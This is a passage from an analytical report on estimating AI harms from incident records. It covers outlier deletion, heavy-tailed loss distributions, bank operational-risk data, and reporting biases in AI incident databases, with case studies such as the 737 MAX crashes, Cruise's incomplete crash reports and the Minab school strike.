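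In the illustration, a forecaster who knew that the tail index was 1.2 would calculate an expected harm of 600 units even from a record with no incident above 100. In practice, the forecaster would have to estimate the index, which is difficult with only a few events, and small errors change the result considerably. An estimate of 1.1 gives 1,100 units, and an estimate of 1.3 gives 433. The shadow mean is therefore more uncertain than the average it replaces, which is usually too low.

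### Deletion, capping and medians

Besides deleting extreme values, a forecaster can limit their influence by capping them, which means replacing every value above a threshold with the threshold itself. Winsorizing is similar, but it replaces the highest values with the largest remaining value. The forecaster can also keep all the data and summarise them with the median.

The table compares these treatments in the illustration, using the box-plot cut-off of 6.03 units for both deletion and capping. The last column shows the result of mistaking the median for an average and multiplying it by the number of incidents.

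| | True value | Deletion | Capping | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents a year | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Severity per incident | 6.00 | 2.05 | 2.51 | 1.78 |
| Expected annual harm | 600 | 181 | 251 | 178 |
| Chance that an incident exceeds 100 units | 1 in 251 | 0 | 0 | No estimate |

Deleting the largest events distorts all four quantities, but it distorts the number of incidents least. A forecaster who needs only that number can avoid the error by counting the incidents before deleting any.

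Capping preserves the incident count and the proportion of incidents above the threshold, which is still 11.6%. It also correctly measures the expected loss of someone whose own loss stops at the threshold, such as an insurer that pays no more than 6.03 units per claim. But the insurer's limit does not protect the people who suffer the rest of the harm, and the capped total is less than half of the true total. Even a cap of 100 units, which affects only 1 incident in 251, lowers the estimate of expected annual harm from 600 to 401.

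The median harm per incident is 1.78 units, which is useful for planning how to handle a typical complaint. It is a poor basis for estimating the harm rate, because the harm rate depends on the size of the largest incidents and the median does not.

The robust methods that performed well on telephone circuits also used medians, but they used them to estimate the monthly change in a series whose typical and average changes were nearly the same. In the illustration, however, the average severity is more than three times the median.

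### Bank losses with and without the top 5%

In *Applying Robust Methods to Operational Risk Modeling*, Chernobai and Rachev (2006) measured the effect of deleting the largest losses from real data. Operational risk is a bank's risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. The data were 233 losses of more than $1 million from external causes, which included fraud by outsiders and natural and man-made disasters. They came from a commercial database of publicly reported cases around the world between 1980 and 2002.

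Removing the highest 5% of losses, twelve in all, lowered the mean from $103 million to $40 million but the median only from $12.9 million to $11.4 million. Based on these figures, the twelve losses made up about 64% of the total. The largest alone, at $6.4 billion, made up more than a quarter.

Chernobai and Rachev then fitted two common curves, the lognormal and the Weibull, to the losses with and without the twelve largest. They used each fit to forecast the following year's expected total loss and two measures of tail risk. The 99% value-at-risk is the yearly loss that should be exceeded once in a hundred years. The 99% conditional value-at-risk is the average loss in years that exceed it.

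| One-year forecast | All losses | Without the top 5% | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, lognormal | $327 million | $154 million | 53% |
| Expected loss, Weibull | $208 million | $88 million | 58% |
| 99% value-at-risk, lognormal | $4.26 billion | $1.64 billion | 61% |
| 99% value-at-risk, Weibull | $2.49 billion | $0.72 billion | 71% |
| 99% conditional value-at-risk, lognormal | $11.6 billion | $3.3 billion | 71% |
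| 99% conditional value-at-risk, Weibull | $4.5 billion | $1.1 billion | 76% |

The reduction is greater for measures of more extreme losses. At the 95% level, value-at-risk fell by 48% with the lognormal curve and 60% with the Weibull. Removing the largest losses barely changed the estimated frequency of events.

Chernobai and Rachev conclude that robust methods can stop banks from overestimating the capital they need. They argue that some extreme events happen only once in 20 or 50 years, so it may not always be reasonable to include them in routine forecasts. They still want banks to estimate capital both with robust methods and with all the losses, using the first estimate to describe the general tendency and the second as the conservative view. The difference between the two could help a bank decide how much to pay for insurance against extreme losses.

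This comparison is a useful check on how far a forecast depends on a few events. It does not show that the lower forecasts are more accurate, because Chernobai and Rachev report no comparison with later losses. They describe a correction for the missing losses below $1 million but none for the twelve largest, which they removed, so the second set of forecasts treats large losses as rarer than they were. The argument about events that happen once in 50 years also fits poorly with a measure designed for a year that comes once in a hundred, because such events are too frequent to leave out.

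Dell'Aquila and Embrechts (2006), in *Extremes and robustness*, give a better defence of robust methods. They argue that a robust fit reduces the weight of observations that do not fit the model that suits most of the data, and these need not be the largest. In one simulation, they mixed 5% of unusually small values into data from a skewed distribution, and the robust method reduced the weight of the small values but not the large ones. If a forecaster's model already has a heavy tail, a robust fit can therefore keep a very severe incident at nearly full weight.

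Their example with real data, Danish fire insurance losses from 1980 to 1990, shows that the choice can still matter. They fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to the 109 losses above 10 million kroner. The ordinary fit gave a tail index of 2.0, and the robust fit, which greatly reduced the weight of some of the largest fires, gave 2.7. The robust fit implies an average amount above the threshold of 11.6 million kroner, about a sixth lower than the ordinary fit's 14.0 million. But it roughly halves the probability that a fire above the threshold exceeds it by more than 100 million kroner, from 1.5% to about 0.8%.

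The two fits differ by no more than the statistical uncertainty in either, so 109 large fires were too few to show which was right. Dell'Aquila and Embrechts let the analyst choose based on knowledge of the data, but insist that the analyst state the choice openly.

Bank regulators have since abandoned banks' own models for this purpose. Under the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*, in force since 2023, the component of the capital calculation that reflects past losses is 15 times a bank's average annual loss over the previous ten years. National supervisors may choose not to apply this component. If they do apply it, a single loss of €100 million adds €150 million to it for ten years and then nothing. A bank that has not yet had its worst loss gets a low figure because a ten-year record can miss rare, large losses, just as two thirds of the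 records in the illustration contain no incident above 100 units.

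## Are AI harms dominated by a few large events?

A few large events probably dominate recorded deaths, because a single air crash accounts for 189 of them. For financial losses and other kinds of harm, the evidence is too thin to tell. Severity ratings don't show how large the largest incidents were, and nobody appears to have fitted a tail index to AI losses or deaths. The best numerical evidence comes from data breaches, nuclear incidents and cyberattacks, where the tail index is about 0.7 and a few events account for much of the harm.

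### Severity ratings

Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed a 10 June 2026 export of the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which contained 1,498 incidents. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents were rated 1, the lowest positive level, and 10 were rated 5, the highest.

According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, the "negligible" level of financial harm includes incidents with no reported financial harm. Many of the 1,166 incidents at that level are therefore probably fake videos, privacy violations and other incidents that cost nobody any money, rather than small losses. At most 332 incidents had a financial rating of 2 or more. Incidents at the top level make up less than 1% of the whole export, but at least 3% of those with more than negligible financial harm.

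Outlier rules work badly on ratings like these. More than three quarters of the incidents have a rating of 1, so the first and third quartiles are both 1 and the interquartile range is zero. Tukey's rule then flags every rating other than 1, and a forecaster who followed it would delete every incident with more than negligible financial harm.

A five-step scale also can't show how heavy the tail is, because the top step has no upper limit. Suppose the highest financial rating started at $1 million. Ten losses of $2 million would all be rated 5, and so would nine losses of $2 million and one of $2 billion, although the second total would be about a hundred times larger. A forecaster who knew the dollar limits of the lower steps could estimate a rough tail index from the number of incidents in each, but the estimate would provide no information about losses beyond the start of the top step.

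The top rating on a severity scale can cover a very wide range of harm. MIT FutureTech, a research group, asked experts to rate future AI risks on a related scale, which defined a catastrophic economic loss as anything from $100 billion to more than $10 trillion. The tracker uses different limits, but a small gap between its ratings can also represent a large difference in harm. In the June export, the 2018 crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 189 people, has a rating of 4 for direct physical harm, while an incident that harmed warehouse workers has a rating of 2.

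Giudici and colleagues also calculated Gini indices, which usually measure how unequally people share something such as income. Here the indices measure how unevenly incidents are spread across the five rating levels, not how much of the harm comes from a few incidents. Environmental harm had the highest index, 0.4612. The formula gives 0.4619 when every incident has the same rating, so nearly all of them have the same rating for environmental harm. That rating is "negligible", since MIT reports only one incident with more than negligible direct environmental damage. Giudici and colleagues caution that a high index does not by itself indicate greater severity.

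The tracker rates individual incidents, so it leaves out harm that builds up across many events, such as job losses. A few incidents could therefore account for most of the recorded harm but not most of the harm AI causes.

### The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 3* concerns MCAS, automated flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. Faulty sensor data caused it to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. The entry's description covers only the Lion Air crash of October 2018, which killed 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed from similar causes in March 2019, killing 157 people. The same page lists this second crash as an unreviewed "variant", the database's term for a similar case that editors group under the first one reported.

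A forecaster could count 189 deaths or 346. The OECD's *Boeing 737 Max AI System Malfunction Leads to Fatal Crashes* (2020) treats both crashes as one incident with 346 deaths. The OECD's *Boeing 737 Max MCAS AI System Linked to Fatal Crashes* (2020) is a separate record of the same crashes, so counting the full death toll for each would give 692. A forecaster could also argue for counting none because, according to a coding note in the AI Incident Database, it is unclear whether MCAS used machine learning or only sophisticated rules.

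Removing the Lion Air crash, which killed 189 people, could greatly reduce the recorded death toll, but the data don't show by how much. In one set of 100 coded entries in the AI Incident Database, the field for lives lost contains only yes or no, and eight entries have a yes. The crash should be one of the eight. If it is, it accounts for more than half of the deaths unless the other seven incidents killed an average of at least 27 people each. If each of the seven killed one person, deleting the crash would lower the total from 196 to 7, a fall of 96%, but the number of fatal incidents would fall only from eight to seven.

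Other summaries of the database have the same limitation. According to *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025), 29 of 72 reliability-related incidents recorded up to October 2021 involved deaths or injuries. Physical harm was common in that group, but the count gives an incident that injured one person the same weight as the loss of an airliner.

### No measured tail index for AI

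Without a fitted tail index, researchers have had to assume how heavy the tail is. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, considers a warehouse that replaces conventional picking machines with AI-driven robots. The model usually draws outcomes from the known distribution for the old machines but, with a small probability ε, draws them from a heavy-tailed generalised Pareto distribution instead. Experts choose ε and the heaviness of the tail, and can revise both once the robots have produced enough data.

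Perrier (2025) makes a theoretical argument in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, supposing that an AI system causes no harm while some quantity, such as its computing resources or the intensity of attacks on it, stays below a critical value. Above that value, the system can suddenly become much more harmful.

In Perrier's working example, once an underlying quantity passes a threshold, harm grows as a power of the excess. The distribution of that quantity then determines whether harm has a Pareto tail. If the quantity were normally distributed, very large harms would be far rarer than under a Pareto distribution. The argument shows how heavy tails could arise, but a forecaster would still have to measure the quantity, and Perrier notes that there is little empirical data on AI risk.

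*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, restricts tail measures to cases with a defensible loss distribution. In other cases, evaluators using the framework report stress scenarios and bounds.

### Tail indices for related risks

Researchers have measured the tails of three related risks and found similar results.

| Risk | Events | Measure of size | Tail index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data breaches, 2000–2008 | 956 | Identities lost | 0.7 ± 0.1 |
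| Nuclear incidents, 1952–2009 | 99 | Financial loss | About 0.7 |
| Cyber events with several victims, 2020–2024 | Over 150 | Weighted number of victims | 0.74 |

The breach data come from *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2010). Most of the breaches occurred in the United States, and the largest, at the retailer TJX, probably exposed more than 90 million identities. The power law fits only breaches of more than about 70,000 identities. Maillart and Sornette attribute the poor fit below that size to missing records of small thefts.

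The number of breaches rose steeply until July 2006 and then levelled off, but the tail index, which describes the relative frequency of large and small breaches, hardly changed. Maillart and Sornette also found no significant difference in the index between businesses, educational institutions, government agencies and medical institutions.

*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) compared losses from nuclear power incidents with the predictions of the industry's safety models, which trace how individual failures could combine into an accident. Each incident had killed someone or caused more than $50,000 in damage. The models underestimated the frequency of losses above $1 billion by a factor of about a hundred.

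Sornette and colleagues suggest that the heavy tail comes from cascades, in which one failure triggers another and the damage multiplies. Suppose an accident has a 50% chance of breaking through each successive safety barrier, and each breach multiplies the damage by 2.7. The probability of an accident causing at least a given amount of damage then halves each time that amount grows 2.7-fold, which gives a tail index of log 2 / log 2.7, or about 0.7. Preventing half of all initial failures would halve the number of accidents but leave this index unchanged.

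The nuclear record fits this pattern. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, the rate of incidents fell by about 70%, but the tail did not change significantly. The tail may still have changed, because 99 incidents divided among three periods could reveal only a large change.

The study of cyber events is the most relevant to AI because it covers failures that affect several organisations at once. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used a language model to find such events in insurance claims. They measured an event's size by the number of organisations that filed claims, adjusted for the number of claims available each year, because deductibles and policy limits distort insured losses. Four events that an earlier study had classed as catastrophes ranked among the ten largest by this measure, so the number of victims is a reasonable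 but rough guide to economic loss.

Henderson and colleagues report an exponent of 1.74. This is the exponent of the probability density, which is one larger than the tail index, so the tail index is 0.74 and an event ten times as large is about 5.5 times rarer. Their printed formula for this calculation mistakenly uses 1.74, but their answer is correct for 0.74.

The power law passed a plausibility test, but the data could not rule out a lognormal distribution, whose tail eventually becomes thinner than a power law's. If the power law holds beyond the observed range, an event a hundred times the size of the 2023 MOVEit breach, the largest in the data, would be expected about once every 206 years. The standard deviation of this estimate across resampled data was 621 years, so the true interval could be very different.

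The formula for the share of harm carried by the top incidents works only for a tail index above 1. For an index below 1, probability theory gives the average ratio of the total to the largest event. In a long record from a Pareto distribution with an index of 0.7, the total is on average only about 3.3 times the largest event (1/(1 − 0.7)). Deleting that one event would therefore remove, on average, at least 30% of the total, even from a record of many thousands of events.

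### How far the results apply to AI

Many AI incidents, such as a judge fining a lawyer for fabricated citations, harm one person or a small group and can't cause losses a million times larger than usual. But a database of mostly such incidents can still have a heavy tail. Suppose that 99% of incidents never exceed 10 units of harm and the other 1% follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 0.7. Every incident above 10 units then belongs to the 1%, so the combined data also have a tail index of 0.7.

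The tail index also depends on what is measured. Two of the three indices describe numbers of identities or victims, and financial loss may grow more slowly than either. Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that the loss per record declines as data breaches get larger. If the loss grew only as the number of identities to the power of 0.7, an index of 0.7 for identities would become 1.0 for money, which is a less extreme but still very heavy tail.

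The agreement between the three studies is also weaker evidence than it appears, because Maillart and Sornette worked on two of them and all three concern risks already known for occasional disasters. Other losses have thinner tails. Dell'Aquila and Embrechts, for example, used an ordinary fit and obtained an index of 2.0 for large Danish fires. The figure of 0.7 is a good reason to take seriously the possibility of a heavy tail for AI harms, particularly for failures that spread through shared software, but it is not an estimate of the AI tail index.

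### Incidents per unit of use

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, argue that AI incidents are becoming less frequent relative to use while the worst ones are becoming more costly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance firm, led the July 2026 report and did the calculations. It would benefit from a larger market for such insurance. The calculation had four steps:

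1. They chose four measures of incidents: entries about generative or frontier AI in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and one combined series each for OpenAI and Anthropic. The company series cover such things as content moderation, banned accounts and reports to a US child-protection centre.
2. They chose five measures of use: ChatGPT's weekly users, Gemini's monthly users, daily messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text and other data that models processed, and business spending on access to models.
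3. They expressed each series relative to its 2023 value where they had one, then averaged the series in each group. Business spending counted twice, to balance the consumer measures.
4. They divided the incident index by the usage index.

By 2025, the incident index had risen to 3.77 times its 2023 level and the usage index to 19.26 times. The ratio of incidents to usage had therefore fallen by about 80%, to 0.196 times its 2023 level.

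This decline is hard to interpret because the incident index mixes actual harm with misuse that companies stopped and with unproven allegations. The index has only three yearly values, and some 2023 data are missing. Trout and colleagues also suspect that the AI Incident Database misses a growing share of incidents as the press loses interest in routine failures, which would exaggerate the decline. Better detection by the companies makes the decline look smaller, because they find more violations.

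The result does not depend on any single series, since leaving out any one of them gives a 2025 ratio between 0.11 and 0.31. But the only comparison within one company shows a much smaller decline. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures rose 5.1-fold and messages to ChatGPT rose 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only about an eighth. This comparison covers a single year and has its own detection bias, but it suggests that much of the 80% decline could come from combining unlike measures.

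Trout and colleagues also removed an outlier from the index. In 2024 OpenAI dropped a feature that made shared chat links discoverable, and it deleted the existing links in bulk. These deletions made up more than 80% of the moderation actions the company took on its own initiative that year. Excluding them made sense because they reflected a change of policy and would have hidden any trend in harmful content.

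Even if the ratio is accurate, harm may have increased. The incident index rose almost fourfold, so total harm would have risen too unless the average incident became much less severe. If average severity rose more than about fivefold, harm per unit of use would also have increased, despite the 80% decline in incidents per unit of use.

### Whether the worst losses are growing

The evidence that the worst losses are growing is a handful of individual cases. Trout and colleagues begin with an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022. They then cite a 2025 lawsuit in which a Minnesota solar company, Wolf River Electric, alleges that false claims in Google's AI search results cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. They also point to a growing number of lawsuits over deaths, each of which they think could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

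These cases show that people now blame generative AI for much more serious harm than a wrongly promised refund. But they don't show that the tail has become heavier, because Trout and colleagues chose prominent examples instead of the largest loss in each year, and several of the sums are allegations or guesses about future settlements. The trend toward more serious harm also applies only to recent kinds of AI, since the Lion Air crash happened four years before the Air Canada case.

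The largest recorded loss also tends to grow simply because there are more incidents. With a tail index of α, the typical size of the largest of n incidents grows in proportion to n^(1/α). If the number of incidents rose 3.77-fold, as in the insurers' index, the largest would typically become about 6.7 times as large with a tail index of 0.7, or 3 times as large with a tail index of 1.2. Maillart and Sornette similarly noted that even if data breaches occur at a constant rate and the distribution of their sizes doesn't change, the cumulative number of stolen identities grows faster than in proportion to time, which makes the internet appear to become more dangerous.

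The difference between a refund and tens of millions of dollars is much larger than this effect. But showing that the tail is getting heavier would require comparing the proportion of incidents above some fixed large loss from year to year, which Trout and colleagues do not do. In MIT's ratings for toxic and malicious content, the share of "negligible" ratings fell each year over a seven-year period. This is evidence that typical severity increased in one category, but it is not much evidence about the most extreme incidents.

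### Shared models, limits and shutdowns

The best reason to expect very large AI losses is that many organisations use the same few models. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that three providers account for over 80% of deployments, so a defect in one provider's model could affect thousands of businesses at once. Human employees make mistakes too, but no single update changes how all of an employer's staff work, as it can with a model.

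Sharing a model affects tail risk more than it affects expected harm. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1% chance a year of losing $50,000 through an AI failure. If the failures are independent, about ten businesses lose money each year, and the total is usually close to $500,000. If all the failures come from one shared defect, the businesses lose nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $50 million in the other. The expected annual loss is $500,000 either way, because expected losses add up whether or not the losses are independent, as *R-BED* notes. But a forecaster who removed the $50 million year as an outlier would estimate the expected loss at zero.

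A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused a shared failure of this kind in 2024. Its cost is uncertain, with Henderson and colleagues using an estimate of $1.7 billion and Trout and colleagues citing estimates of tens of billions for the United States alone. An error of this size in the cost of the largest event would greatly change any estimate of average severity, even if every smaller loss were measured exactly.

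Limits on exposure make extreme losses less likely. An organisation can't lose more identities than it holds, and Maillart and Sornette found that doubling the number of employees increased the size of the largest losses about 2.5-fold. A plane crash can't kill more people than are on board or nearby. These limits are weaker when many organisations use the same AI model, because the exposure then includes all of them.

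People can also stop a failure before it reaches its full size. During the NotPetya cyberattack, companies not yet infected switched off their computers as news of the attack spread. Henderson and colleagues see such reactions as a reason to think their power law overestimates the largest losses. An AI provider could react even faster by withdrawing a faulty model from all its customers at once, but it could not recall copies that others had already downloaded.

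Shutdowns help only if somebody notices the problem and acts on it in time. The attack on TJX went on for several years before the company discovered it. After the Lion Air crash, the 737 MAX stayed in service for more than four months, until the Ethiopian Airlines crash killed another 157 people.

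## Which AI incidents reach the records, and which are left out?

Sudden, visible harms with an obvious link to AI are the most likely to reach the records. Harm that builds up slowly or affects many people a little often goes unrecorded, however large the total. The records therefore contain too many dramatic events relative to minor ones. Deleting dramatic events does not correct this, because it removes records of real harm without adding the missing incidents.

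*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters between an incident and a public database. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise AI as a cause, and make a record that survives. That record must reach a person who reports it. A database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition.

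An incident has to pass all six filters to reach the records, so a modest advantage at each one can make one kind of incident far more common in the records than another. For illustration, an incident with a 95% chance of passing each filter has a 74% chance of passing all six. At 80% per filter the overall chance is 26%, and at 50% it is under 2%.

### Noticing the harm

People rarely overlook a fatal crash, but most chatbot conversations are private. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that when users in the United States sought support, chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. They combined estimates of weekly users with OpenAI's figures for the share of users whose conversations show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent (about 0.15% a week) and for the share of its chatbot's responses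 that were undesirable.

The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, and only six of the twelve described individual people. The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's figures to every chatbot, and a bad response does not always lead to an injury. But even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, the database would contain only a tiny fraction of these failures, mostly ones with severe outcomes.

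Severe harm can also go unnoticed if no single victim suffers much of it. Mengesha and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist investigates, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone identifying the pattern. Paeth and colleagues warn that harm distributed across thousands of people may be impossible to observe in any one of them. Such harm could add up to an extreme event that never appears in the data.

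### Attributing the harm to AI

A serious accident is more likely to bring in investigators who can establish what the AI system did. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) cites a study of the first pedestrian death caused by a self-driving car. That study used detailed reports, including official investigations, to identify 24 sources of risk. Richards, Benn and Zilka note that most incidents in the AI Incident Database have had no such investigation.

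Investigators do not always establish what part AI played in an incident, or publish what they find. For example, AI's part in the February 2026 US strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, remains in dispute. A UN mission counted 157 deaths in the strike, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

The US military was using the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by Palantir. The Next Web (2026) reported that Maven uses Anthropic's Claude and other AI tools to generate and rank targets. EconoTimes relayed a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site. According to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), an unreleased Pentagon review reportedly found that reliance on Palantir's system, outdated intelligence, and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm contributed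 to the strike.

Other accounts focus more on people and outdated data. Futurism, citing the *New York Times*, reported a preliminary finding that officers had created the target coordinates from outdated data. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) also traces the error to a military record that nobody had adequately updated after the site changed. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials say that AI systems in the war largely performed as programmed. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a human made the final decision. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role Claude had played.

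These accounts can all be true, because a system can process an outdated record as designed and still help to put a school on a target list. The Pentagon's findings might show how much the system contributed. Members of Congress demanded their release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not published them by late October.

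Whether the strike counts as an AI incident therefore depends on the standard of proof. The AI Incident Database accepts allegations, so the title of its *Incident 1492* includes the words "purportedly" and "reportedly". The OECD's definition covers harm that an AI system leads to directly or indirectly. A stricter rule might count the strike only if the deaths would not have happened without the AI system. Paeth and colleagues think that even people with inside knowledge sometimes cannot answer that kind of question.

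Including the strike in a forecast of deaths would add 157 to the count. A forecaster who thought there was a 40% chance that AI contributed could enter 40% of the deaths, or about 63. This would give a reasonable expected total, but it would distort the tail risk by replacing a possible event of 157 deaths with a certain event of 63. Running the forecast once with the strike and once without it avoids that problem.

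The same standard also has to apply to small incidents. Many entries in the AI Incident Database are based on allegations. A forecaster who accepts those but demands proof of causation for the strike is, in effect, removing an outlier because of its size.

### Disclosing what happened

Companies know most about their own failures, but they seldom report them in public. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared AI incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator. For 1,901 incidents, at least one company involved had filed both before and after the event. The companies reported 33 of these incidents, or 1.7%. Richards and colleagues found that only 5.8% of new incidents in the AI Incident Database had a public response from a developer or deployer.

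Securities filings are more likely to include harms that cost the company money. Companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, so a loss that could ruin a small firm may not matter to Alphabet's shareholders. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. These figures include general warnings as well as reports of actual events, and exclude private companies such as OpenAI.

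A company has more reason to hide a serious failure than a trivial one, because the penalties are larger, but victims, police and journalists make a serious failure harder to hide. As a result, an incident can reach the records without its worst details.

This happened with Cruise, a company that ran driverless cars in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The car did not detect that she was underneath it. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

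The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, required a written report within a day and an update after ten days. Both had to describe what happened before, during and after the crash. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise omitted the dragging from both reports and first included it on 3 November, a month after the crash. Cruise agreed to pay a civil penalty of $1.5 million.

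Cruise also admitted the omission to federal prosecutors and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The morning after the crash, employees had tried to show NHTSA a video of it, but technical problems kept the part that showed the dragging from playing. They gave NHTSA a copy that day but did not correct the written report.

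NHTSA had the video within a day, but Cruise's written reports understated the crash for a month. A forecaster who relied on those reports would have counted the crash but underestimated its severity. No outlier rule could have caught the error, because the omission made the crash look more ordinary than it was. Cruise later added missing details to four other reports, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries, so its omissions were not limited to severe crashes.

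### What editors and software accept

The AI Incident Database's editors are unlikely to reject a severe event. Richards and colleagues note that the database's rules do not define harm strictly and that contributors need only a "plausible argument" that harm occurred. But editors can accept only what somebody submits, and Mengesha and colleagues report that most contributors send in articles they happen to read. An event that gets no press coverage is therefore unlikely to be recorded.

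How editors group events affects their measured severity. Paeth and colleagues cite an entry about a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. They explain that reports often group such crashes without enough detail to tell them apart. The single entry may then look like an outlier, as with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

The OECD's software, by contrast, tends to split one event into several entries. It processes news in a rolling four-day window, so articles about the same event that appear further apart can become separate entries. Severe events are especially prone to this because they attract coverage for months. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for chatbot cases involving self-harm, they found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem,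 one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The Minab strike has at least four OECD entries. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) gives over 175 deaths, and *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) gives 165 to 180. In April the monitor added *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026), which mentions the school without a separate toll. The June entry, *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* (2026), gives around 120 children. Adding the three tolls together gives at least 460 deaths, nearly three times the UN mission's count. Merging the entries corrects this error, but deleting them all as outliers would remove the strike from the data.

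Some entries in the AI Incident Database are summaries rather than reports of a single event. The language model that assessed each entry in the search estimated that the 2025 matches involved between 10,014 and 110,025 cases of harm. Nearly all of those cases came from two entries, one about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking and one about harmful chatbot characters on several platforms. An outlier rule would flag both, but the problem is that each covers many conversations and does not belong in a list of single events.

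Because of these differences, a forecaster who uses only one database could get a very different picture. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from a repository called AIAAIC and only 47 from the AI Incident Database. The paper excluded duplicates, so these figures do not show how many relevant incidents each database held.

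### Would removing dramatic events restore the balance?

Severe events are over-represented in AI incident records, mainly because minor incidents are missing. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that databases built from news over-represent acute, dramatic events, and Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, also say that incident databases favour highly visible ones. A forecaster might delete some severe incidents to make the data more representative, but this would not restore the missing minor ones.

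Suppose in one year AI systems cause 1,000 minor incidents that cost $1,000 each and five severe ones that cost $1 million each. The database records 2% of the minor incidents and 80% of the severe ones, so it contains 20 minor and four severe incidents.

| | What happened | Recorded | Severe incidents deleted | Weighted by reporting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 1,005 | 24 | 20 | 1,005 |
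| Total loss | $6,000,000 | $4,020,000 | $20,000 | $6,000,000 |
| Average loss | $5,970 | $167,500 | $1,000 | $5,970 |

The recorded average loss is 28 times the true average, which is consistent with the objection, but the recorded total is a third too low. Deleting the severe incidents reduces the average to about a sixth of the true average and leaves only 0.3% of the total loss.

Weighting corrects both figures by dividing the number of recorded incidents at each severity by the probability that such an incident is recorded. The 20 minor incidents stand for 20/0.02, or 1,000, and the four severe ones for 4/0.8, or five. Since a probability can't exceed 1, every genuine incident has a weight of at least 1. Deleting one gives it a weight of zero, which isn't consistent with any reporting probability.

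Removing only some of the severe incidents can restore the right proportions, but it requires the same information. The forecaster would have to keep each severe incident with a probability of 0.02/0.8, or 2.5%, so that severe and minor incidents were equally likely to end up in the data. In about 90% of attempts, none of the four severe incidents would remain. The forecaster would then have to multiply the total by 50 to account for unreported incidents. This gives the right answer on average, but it discards most of the evidence about severe losses.

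Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI incidents in general. If the database recorded 1% of minor incidents instead of the assumed 2%, the estimated total loss would rise from $6 million to $7 million. If it recorded 40% of severe incidents instead of the assumed 80%, the estimate would rise to $11 million. The estimated total loss therefore depends most on the reporting rate for severe incidents, although the estimated number of incidents depends most on the rate for minor ones. Weighting also can't account for severities at which the database has no incidents, so losses larger than any on record have to be estimated separately.

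Comparing two databases can give an estimate of the reporting probability. If one database has 100 incidents of a certain severity, another has 80, and 40 appear in both, then the second contains 40% of the first one's incidents. If it contains the same share of all incidents of that severity, there are 80/0.4, or 200, in total. This method assumes that the databases collect incidents independently. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor both depend on the news, so they probably share more incidents than independent databases would. In the example, an overlap of 60 instead of 40 would lower the estimated total to 133 and make the records look more complete than they are. Official crash reports offer a better comparison for self-driving cars, but few other uses of AI have an equivalent.

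### Bounds for unreported incidents

A forecaster who can't estimate the reporting probabilities can calculate the range of results that the missing incidents allow. The range widens as the fraction of unreported incidents, ρ, increases. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, and Srivastava and Sah recommend it for testing whether more automated systems cause more harm.

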